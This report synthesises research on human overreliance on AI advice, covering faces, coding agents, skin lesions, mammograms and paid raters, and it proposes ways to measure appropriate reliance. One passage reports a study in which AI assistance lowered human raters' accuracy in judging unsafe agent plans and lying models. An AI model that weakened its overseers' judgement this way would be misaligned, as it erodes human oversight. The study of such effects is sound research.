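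Conversation with an AI adviser may affect people's trust more than the label "AI" does. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them synthetic. Each face came with a card predicting "real" or "synthetic", and half the predictions were wrong. Participants who believed the predictions came from an AI followed, on average, 30.5 of the 40 correct ones and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. Those who believed they came from people followed 30.2 and 16.7, and the difference was not significant. By contrast, when Jones and colleagues had people converse with advisers, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

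In the face experiment, among people who received AI predictions, those with fewer negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those given human predictions, trust in other people showed no such link. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. That is a strong claim, since the two groups performed equally well. The link with attitudes is also only a correlation, though it fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

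### People without subject knowledge have nothing to check against

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants had to identify a terrorist from a group of people with almost no information. Nobody chose person C without advice, but 35% did when the researchers said that an AI had identified C. Asked why, they wrote that they trusted AI or that it "makes no mistakes". Copying the AI could be reasonable, since a weak clue is better than none, but it was a mistake to believe that the clue could not be wrong.

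The study of coding agents shows how much subject knowledge helps. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks the code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

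Beginners fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so it did not make up for a lack of programming skill. Even the advanced programmers missed over 40% of the defects. Their knowledge helped only when they used it, which took time. On average, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

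In the Google survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious. Kelley and colleagues note that this rule lets through any error the user can't spot. A programmer may notice odd code, but a person looking at an app's assessment of a mole has little basis for suspicion.

### Responsibility seems to pass to the machine

People who follow a tool's advice can feel that the tool made the decision. *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists a wish to avoid responsibility among the possible causes of overreliance. An employer can encourage this by treating AI systems as authoritative, which, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), signals to staff that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. Some people in the Google survey said they check because they are responsible for the outcome: "Always as I am responsible for the results."

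Handing over responsibility is the mechanism with the least direct evidence. Shaw and Nave include it in their definition of "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer without scrutiny, but they measured accuracy, confidence and chatbot use, not whom people held responsible.

The nearest test of accountability comes from Marcoccia and colleagues, who made some participants pay for their mistakes. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". In the experiment that reminded people of this before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among those without it. People with AI also asked for its advice less often and got more answers right (16% instead of 11%). Going by these shares, they still lost about 6 cents per question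 on average, while people without AI lost about half a cent. Small sums are a poor stand-in for having to answer to a patient or a court, so a stronger sense of responsibility might have a larger effect.

### What people learn from the errors they see

Overreliance persists because people rely less on a tool only when they find out about its errors, and even then they adjust only partly.

In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who got feedback after each conversation came to trust an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Trust started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors. Much real use resembles the condition without feedback. For example, a judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score never learns whether the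 defendant would have offended if released.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much visible errors reduce use. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25, so bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants undervalued the tool most when it had failed only once. Caution may explain some of the low bids, since participants had to write the instructions themselves and might have expected to do it badly. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids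 significantly more than failures on hard ones.

Vigilance after an error may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the coding agent had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and a comparison of all the silent defects before and after a visible failure showed no difference on average.

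### What happens when the tool is usually right

The AI was wrong half the time in the experiments on reasoning and faces, and almost always in the one on films. These designs show how people respond to errors, but not how often errors harm people who use ordinary tools. In the film experiment, the researchers also tested three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

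Shaw and Nave's figures imply that if a chatbot is right on a share *a* of questions, people with access to it should get about 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) per cent right. That exceeds the 45.8% scored by people working alone whenever *a* is above about 36%. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would get about 67% right. This assumes they would follow a better chatbot no more often, though they might well do so. Someone who always followed that chatbot would get 90% right, so most of the wrong answers would come from ignoring good advice.

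Experiments that leave the AI's errors as they are can produce very different results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from AI. The AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, while teams missed correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. Errors therefore did less damage overall than missed help, but the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

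### When deferring is rational

A user who can't tell which of an accurate tool's answers are wrong does best to accept them all, because most of the answers they rejected would be right. This may be true even for a user who has some ability to spot wrong answers. In the faces experiment, participants rejected 22.1 of the 40 wrong AI predictions and 9.5 of the 40 right ones. At those rejection rates, they would have done better to accept every prediction if the AI had been right more than about 70% of the time.

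*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a stronger, philosophical version of this argument, in which the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons on a question, not just add to them. Patients already treat doctors roughly this way. A patient who gave her own hunch some weight against the diagnosis would, on average, move away from the truth. On this view, the film experiment does not show that its participants were irrational, because they had reason to think that an AI would know more about obscure films than they did, and nobody had told them its advice was wrong.

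Several of the researchers see some justification for deferring to AI. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of their work, says deference can be "entirely rational" on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) acknowledges that always following a more accurate system can improve results, but does not count this as appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying. A domain novice may be unable to meet that standard, and good results matter more than meeting it.

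The argument for accepting a tool's answer depends on the tool being better than the user at the question, and users often have no evidence that it is. The people who copied the AI's choice of terrorist had seen no record of its accuracy, only a claim that an AI had made the choice. The argument also fails when the user has relevant information that the tool lacks, such as a symptom that a photo can't show. The user should then consider that information along with the tool's answer.

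Even when people have good reason to defer to a tool in general, some answers may still be worth checking. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues that nobody can call a user overreliant without first defining how much checking would be best. A rough rule is that a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error, times the chance that the check would catch it, times the harm avoided, exceeds the burden of checking. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and a five-minute check catches half its errors, checking is worthwhile only when an error would do as much harm as losing more than 500 minutes, or about eight hours. A missed melanoma easily exceeds that threshold, unlike most wrong answers about films.

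## How to test whether users rely on a tool too much or too little

An organisation needs to know how often users would catch a tool's errors to judge whether checking the tool is worthwhile. A supplier's accuracy figures don't include this, because they describe the software alone. The organisation can find out only by watching some of its own staff, patients or students use the tool on cases with known answers, including some the tool gets wrong.

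### A test procedure

Suppose a group of medical practices wants its nurses to use software that examines a photo of a skin lesion and advises "refer" or "don't refer". A test could run as follows.

1. Recruit the people who will use the tool. Here that means ordinary practice nurses, including some who are new to the job, and not the dermatologists who helped choose the software.
2. Collect realistic cases with reliable answers. The lesions should resemble those the nurses see at work, and the answers should come from biopsies or long follow-up. The answers have to be much more reliable than the tool. If each is independently wrong in 5 of 100 yes-or-no cases, half of the tool's apparent errors are really mistakes in the answer key.
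3. Record a judgement without the tool and a judgement with it.
4. Include errors that the tool really made in earlier trials, both missed cancers and false alarms. The nurses should know that the tool can be wrong, but not where.
5. Report the results separately for right advice and wrong advice.

One of the two ways to get both judgements is to have each nurse judge a lesion alone, see the advice and then give a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) recommend this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because a nurse who agrees with correct advice might have given the same answer without it, and only her first answer shows whether she would have.

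However, answering first can change how people use the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest in which some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's and others saw the AI's straight away. Those who predicted first came closer to the ideal rate of following the AI, although they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. So if the nurses will see the advice immediately at work, a test that makes them answer first may make their use of it look better than it will be. The second way avoids this by randomly assigning nurses to work either without the tool or with it exactly as they would in practice. This gives a fair comparison of the two groups but can't show which individual answers the advice changed, so testers should use both methods if they have the resources.

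Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice matters because a combined figure can improve while users catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

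### The basic measures

Suppose the nurses judge 100 lesions and the tool is correct about 85 of them. They accept 95% of its correct advice and 80% of its wrong advice. Accepting correct advice gives them 0.95 × 85 = 80.75 correct decisions. Because each question has only two answers, rejecting wrong advice gives them another 0.20 × 15 = 3. Their average score is 83.75, slightly below the 85 the tool would score alone.

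| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% |
| Underreliance rate | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 4.25 ÷ 85 = 5% |
| Error-detection rate | correct decisions despite wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
| Agreement | advice accepted ÷ all advice | 92.75 ÷ 100 = 93% |
| Accuracy with the tool | correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 83.75 ÷ 100 = 84% |

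In a yes-or-no task, the error-detection rate is simply what remains after subtracting the overreliance rate from 100%. With more than two options, someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so a tester has to count both. For a yes-or-no tool that is right in a share *a* of cases, the measures combine like this:

accuracy with the tool = *a* × (1 − underreliance rate) + (1 − *a*) × error-detection rate

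If the nurses rejected 60% of the wrong advice and still accepted 95% of the right advice, they would score 80.75 + 9 = 89.75, nearly five points better than the tool. They would beat the tool if they rejected more than about 28% of its wrong advice, because that would make up for the 4.25 cases they lose by rejecting right advice.

This improvement would barely show in the agreement rate, which would fall only from 93% to 87%. A manager who counted only the nurses' overrides of the tool would see them rise from 7 to 13 per 100 cases, and might well conclude that something had gone wrong.

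Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether users rely on a tool too much or too little. Nurses who caught 60% of the errors but rejected 12% of the right advice would score about 84, like the nurses in the table, but they would need help accepting good advice rather than noticing bad advice. For a skin tool, the tester should also count missed cancers and false alarms separately, because they do very different amounts of harm.

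### Whether the advice changed anyone's mind

Agreement with a tool can be a misleading measure of how much users rely on it, though it is often treated as evidence of reliance. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) shows this. In one of the four medical studies it analysed, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Their final answers agreed with the AI in 71% of cases, but they changed their answers to match the AI's in only 3%. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice, and two independent judges with accuracies of 79% and 80% would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions.

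Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out the cases in which the advice matches the user's first answer. They calculate two ratios from the disagreements:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

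Suppose that without the tool the nurses are right about 70 of the 100 lesions: 60 of the 85 that the tool gets right and 10 of the 15 that it gets wrong. Right advice contradicts them in 25 cases, and wrong advice contradicts them in 10. If they never abandon an answer that the tool confirms, they switch to the right advice in 20.75 of the 25 cases (83%) and keep their own right answer in 3 of the 10 (30%).

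Unlike the basic measures, these ratios show how the tool's advice changes what the nurses would have decided alone. On the tool's 15 errors, the nurses would have been right 10 times without it, but were right only three times with it. They knew enough to catch most of the errors but usually followed the tool's advice instead. The tool still raises their overall score from 70 to 83.75, so a before-and-after comparison of accuracy would make the purchase look like a clear success.

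Each ratio is easy to maximise on its own. A nurse who always follows the tool scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. If users switch at random, the two ratios add up to about 100%, so only a clearly higher sum suggests that they can tell right advice from wrong. The nurses' ratios add up to 113%.

This sum changes how to read Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's advice. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and kept their own right answers 71.9% of the time when the advice was wrong. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. The researchers took the 71.9% as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants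 seem to have been reluctant to change their answers whether the advice was right or wrong. When the software highlighted the words behind its verdict, the ratios were 38.9% and 69.5%, which is better evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong, though still weak.

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who received explanations containing examples switched to correct advice more often than those who saw only the features behind the prediction. But they kept their own correct answers less often than people who got no explanation. Someone who saw only the first ratio could have concluded that the examples improved reliance.

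Campagner and colleagues prefer a single score that counts switching to right advice and deciding correctly despite wrong advice. It also counts gaining confidence when right advice confirms a right answer, and losing confidence when wrong advice confirms a wrong one. Scores ranged from 0.28 for the knee scans to 0.52 for a study of heart traces, although agreement was between 71% and 81% in all four studies. Including confidence is sensible because advice can affect people without changing their answer. However, a radiologist who is already certain and right can't become more confident, so each time the AI correctly confirms her answer, it lowers her score. This may partly explain why the knee specialists scored so low.

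### How well an ideal user could have done

The nurses score lower than the tool, which suggests that they should follow it more, but 12 of their 16.25 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions like this because it judges each decision by its outcome, which the user can't know in advance. They propose comparing the user with an ideal user who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it.

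Their measure starts from the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the tool:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = tool's answer | tool's answer ≠ user's own answer)

For Guo and colleagues, overreliance means having a higher reliance level than the ideal user, and underreliance means having a lower one. They then compare four scores:

- *R*₀ is the score from always following the tool or always following the user's own judgement, whichever is better.
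- *R* is the score of an ideal user who chooses between the two answers case by case.
- *R*ₘ is the score of an ideal user who has to follow the tool as often as the real users do, but picks the best cases in which to do so.
- *B* is the real users' score.

The difference between the ideal and the real score then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

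Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the nurses' test, *R*₀ is 85 and *B* is 83.75. The nurse and the tool disagree on 35 lesions. Suppose hair partly covers 13 of these, and the nurse is right on nine of them and the tool on four. The tool is right on 21 of the other 22. An ideal nurse would trust herself when she saw hair and the tool when she didn't. She would get 30 of the 35 disagreements right, plus the 60 lesions on which both were right from the start, so *R* is 90.

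This ideal nurse follows the tool in 22 of the 35 disagreements (63%), whereas the real nurses follow it in 27.75 (79%), so they overrely by this definition too. If the ideal nurse had to follow the tool 27.75 times, she would score about 87.8 (*R*ₘ). The real nurses therefore lose about 2.2 cases by following the tool too often and about 4 by following it in the wrong cases. These losses are 0.44 and 0.81 of the five points that an ideal nurse could add. A general warning to trust the tool less could recover at most 2.2 cases, while teaching the nurses to look out for hair could recover far more.

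Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. Nearly all of the participants' loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. They also followed it more often than an ideal user would have, which the original researchers had suspected was why explanations failed to help, but this reduced their performance very little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by overruling it, so a buyer with that result has no reason to train people to override the tool.

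Campagner and colleagues object that this approach ignores the rejection of wrong advice. The objection is fair for the reliance level alone, but the discrimination loss does count wrong advice that users should have rejected. A more practical problem is that the ideal score is hard to estimate. When almost every case is unique, a computer that works out the best choice from the test results uses hindsight and sets the standard too high. Guo and colleagues also group similar cases, which gives a lower estimate, and recommend looking at both estimates. Their method only covers choices between the user's answer and the tool's, so it doesn't suit a prison sentence in months or an essay mark, where people often settle somewhere in between. A small organisation can reasonably use just the basic measures and the two ratios, then check the accepted errors for a visible sign such as hair.

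### A large test in which the average hid the damage

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, and others asked raters to oversee AI systems, for instance by deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. Claude Sonnet listed up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, or Gemini split the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

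| Questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|
| All, with Sonnet's list | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All, with Gemini's smaller tasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because large losses on questions the models got wrong nearly cancelled out large gains on questions they got right. Where the models were right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet's list and by 11.5 with Gemini's tasks. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of all questions, so for every 100 questions overall, its list was associated with about five more correct answers where Sonnet was right and nearly six fewer where it was wrong. The losses fell on the cases that call for a human overseer. For example, raters working alone correctly judged 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans, but only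 81.2% with Sonnet's list and 84.9% with Gemini's tasks.

Offering several answers did little to protect people from a wrong one. The list was in random order and did not show which answer Sonnet preferred. But on the questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time.

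Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not causal estimates. They ran the conditions as separate studies over about a month and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. But a difference in general ability would not easily explain the pattern, because weaker raters should have done worse on both kinds of question, whereas the raters with help did better on one and worse on the other.

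A second problem is that "wrong" refers to the answer each model gave when working alone, not to the advice a rater saw. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping raters, so their advice must sometimes have differed from their own answers. The 20.6% is therefore not quite an error-detection rate. A buyer can easily avoid both problems by assigning users at random and saving a copy of every piece of advice they see.

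### What spoils a test

#### The wrong people and invented tools

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty of them used laypeople or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Shi and colleagues' raters came from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks for a living. Using laypeople or crowd workers is less of a problem when testing an app that anyone can download. But a crowd worker deciding whether an imaginary defendant will be re-arrested is a poor stand-in for a judge, because the worker knows less, has less to lose and has no caseload. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, so researchers can't simply adjust for it.

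Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI. So did three of the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, with the accuracy fixed at 70% or 80%. In the study of heart traces, a cardiologist wrote the "AI" explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. Simulation lets researchers control what people see, and it may be the only option before a tool exists. But real errors tend to have causes that users may learn to recognise, such as hair on a lesion, and invented errors can be much easier or much harder to spot than real ones. An organisation that already has a real product therefore has little reason to test a simulation instead.

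#### Unrealistic error rates and too few errors

The model in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it classified exactly half of them correctly. Participants working alone were correct about 55% of the time, so they had little reason to follow the model on those reviews. The low rate of switching to correct advice is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat the same model at its normal accuracy.

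Researchers add errors because accurate tools make so few. A tool that is right 98% of the time makes about two errors in 100 cases. Even the nurses' test has only 15 errors. If one nurse catches three of them, her true error-detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. Twenty nurses would give 300 judgements, and if those were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points either way. But they all concern the same 15 lesions, so they aren't independent, and a few unusually obvious errors could raise the whole average. Including more distinct errors therefore improves the estimate more than adding nurses who judge the same ones.

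The two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues require even more cases, because they use only the cases where the person and the tool disagree. Campagner and colleagues point this out and propose odds ratios that include every case. That doesn't really solve the problem, because even a hundred cases of good advice don't show how people respond to bad advice. In one of Campagner and colleagues' studies, seven orthopaedists judged 12 X-rays with a model that was 78% accurate. If it was equally accurate on those 12, it gave wrong advice on only two or three.

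One solution is to include extra errors in the test and then put the tool's real accuracy into the formula for accuracy with the tool. Suppose nurses see right and wrong advice equally often, and accept 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. They would score only 57.5% in the test, but the formula would predict 83.75% with a tool that is 85% accurate. This prediction will tend to be too optimistic, because it assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, and someone who has just seen several bad suggestions is probably more alert. It is safer to keep the error rate realistic and divide a large number of cases among many participants. If 25 nurses each judged 100 different cases with a tool that is 98% accurate, they would see about 50 distinct errors in total.

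#### Asking about trust instead of watching behaviour

Trust is an attitude that people don't always act on, so a supplier's questionnaire showing that users trust its product doesn't measure how much they rely on it. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had received feedback on their answers rated a bad assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI made up facts and was weak at mathematics, but relied on it heavily.

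*Show me the evidence* tested AI help with fact-checking and found that trust ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. The overall correlation was positive (0.425), but there were also negative correlations within individual groups, which makes trust ratings seem an even less reliable substitute for measuring behaviour.

Questionnaires can still be useful alongside a behavioural test. Jones and colleagues found that people's ratings mostly matched their behaviour, and that where the two differed, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the adviser's quality. If nurses say that a tool is poor but follow it anyway, the tester should ask what makes it hard to disagree rather than warn them again about its accuracy. The obstacle might be lack of time or a form that requires a written reason for every override.

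#### Participants who don't know what counts as a good decision

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call users biased only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. This includes how the researchers will score their decisions, how common each outcome is, and how the tool's output relates to the truth. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's judgement, only ten met this standard.

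In their example, someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Likewise, if the nurses are not told that their test counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment equally, it will record sensible caution as poor judgement. The tester should explain the scoring in advance and weight each error by how serious it is in practice.

It is less obvious whether to tell participants how accurate the tool is. Telling them makes the test unrealistic if nurses won't know this at work, but otherwise the organisation can't tell whether they are biased or merely uninformed. It can test one group with the information and one without. If the informed group does much better, the easiest remedy is to show the tool's accuracy on the screen.

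#### Errors in handling the results

Shi and colleagues report two mistakes that nearly reversed some of their findings. On one set of questions, leftover data from an earlier stage gave the unassisted condition about seven raters per question, while the assisted conditions had about three. The most common answer among seven people is more accurate than among three, so working without help looked better than it was. On another set, the software discarded answers typed in an unexpected format. This removed 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those given with Gemini's tasks, where the screen controlled the format. The difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions. They recommend that future studies check, separately for each condition, how many ratings each question has and whether the software reads the answers correctly.

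## Health: patients and clinicians

Researchers have run a real test much like the invented one with nurses in the last section. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photos of skin to 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, along with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Their study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. It is probably the best source on how far medical knowledge protects people from a tool's errors, although it shows less about the physicians than most accounts of it suggest.

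### Lay people judging moles

The lay participants had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma. Each then classified 12 photos as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photos so that the AI was right about ten of the 12, which is close to its normal accuracy on this task.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction and one of four kinds of support for it. Some saw only how confident the AI was. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, or three similar photos with the same diagnosis. The last group read a short explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's prediction, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for it to a lay person.

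Some participants judged each photo on their own before they saw the AI's advice (human-first). The rest saw the advice from the start (AI-first) and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

With the AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy rose on the photos the AI got right but fell by more on those it got wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

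| What people saw with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Net change with 10 of 12 right | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.7 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | 62% |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

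For an AI that is right in a share *a* of cases, the net change with written explanations is:

net change = 13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*)

At an accuracy of ten out of 12, the change is 11.2 − 3.5, or about 7.7 points. It is zero when *a* = 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. Below that accuracy, lay people would do worse with the same explanations than if they judged the moles alone.

The break-even point is nearly the same for all four kinds of support. Written explanations increased the gains and losses by roughly the same proportion, so they seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them see when it was wrong. Following an accurate AI more often improves results on average. Lay people would have scored 83% by copying every prediction, compared with the 75.8% they achieved.

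The 61% figure depends on the gains and losses staying the same with a worse tool. They might change, because a worse tool may make mistakes that are easier to notice, and people may follow a tool less once they notice its mistakes. The calculation also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad.

That second assumption matters here because nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on those but only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma gain could easily be chance. So the AI spared people some false alarms but did not help them find more cancers. A company could truthfully advertise that such a tool makes users more accurate, and a buyer would probably assume that it helps them catch more melanomas.

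Some of the wrong explanations were persuasive because they were partly true. In one case the AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign, but a lay person has no way of knowing how much is normal. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations they rated as poor still improved people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poorly matched photos did. The researchers had told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made its explanations sound more confident. A consumer chatbot that hedges its answers might have a smaller effect.

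In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray by it. The evidence is that "deferential" participants, those who gave no right answer when the AI was wrong, scored 65.8% on their own, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. But each person saw only two wrong predictions, so someone who ignored the AI completely would count as deferential if she misjudged both of those moles, and people who are bad at judging moles will do that more often. Xu may well be right, but the study's definition of deference produces part of this difference by itself.

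### Whether the physicians resisted the AI's errors

The physicians had a much harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photo, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With the AI, this rose to about 33%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall", and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, repeats the point.

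However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They saw about 380 wrong predictions in all, two or three each. If their unaided accuracy on those photos was typical, they would have got only about 44 right without the AI. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her accuracy doesn't change. The study mainly measured changes in accuracy, which cannot reveal such switches, though it includes examples of photos on which physicians followed a wrong prediction. A better measure would be how often physicians who started with a different diagnosis switched to the AI's wrong one.

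By this report's definitions, the physicians' most visible problem was underreliance. Their first choice was right 33% of the time, but would have been right about 79% of the time if they had copied the AI's diagnosis. The share who named the right diagnosis anywhere in their three answers rose from 16.1% to almost 60%, so they often seem to have listed it second or third. People who are reluctant to put an AI's diagnosis first will resist its right answers as well as its errors.

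Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjusting for age, knowledge of skin disease and other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. Both groups did the same task, whereas lay people did a different one, which alone might explain the difference between lay people and physicians.

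This is some evidence that training matters, but the evidence depends on the same measure of deference. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would get two photos in a row wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and would then count as deferential. A student who knows less would get both wrong more often. The measure therefore does not reliably distinguish people who follow the AI from people who don't know the answer.

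Columbia DBMI also states that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the study's figures don't show a steady increase. Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 16 percentage points lower among those with ten to 20 years. Among those with more than 20 years, it was only 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

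Seeing the AI's advice first made some physicians more deferential to it. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the advice first than when they made their own judgment first. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, so these results alone don't justify asking clinicians to judge first.

### When experienced readers have something to lose

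An earlier experiment tested specialists on a task they were good at. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a rating for each image and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

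| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch expresses surprise that the AI's suggestions also harmed the decisions of highly experienced radiologists. The results cast doubt on the idea that expertise makes clinicians immune to wrong advice. The primary care physicians may have seemed immune to it only because they so seldom knew the answer to begin with.

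The three groups' accuracy differs by less than 3 percentage points when the suggestion is right and by almost 26 when it is wrong. A hospital could therefore watch its junior radiologists do well for months with an accurate tool and learn almost nothing about whether they would catch its errors. If the tool were right 95% of the time and these percentages held, inexperienced readers would average about 77% accuracy and very experienced ones about 80%.

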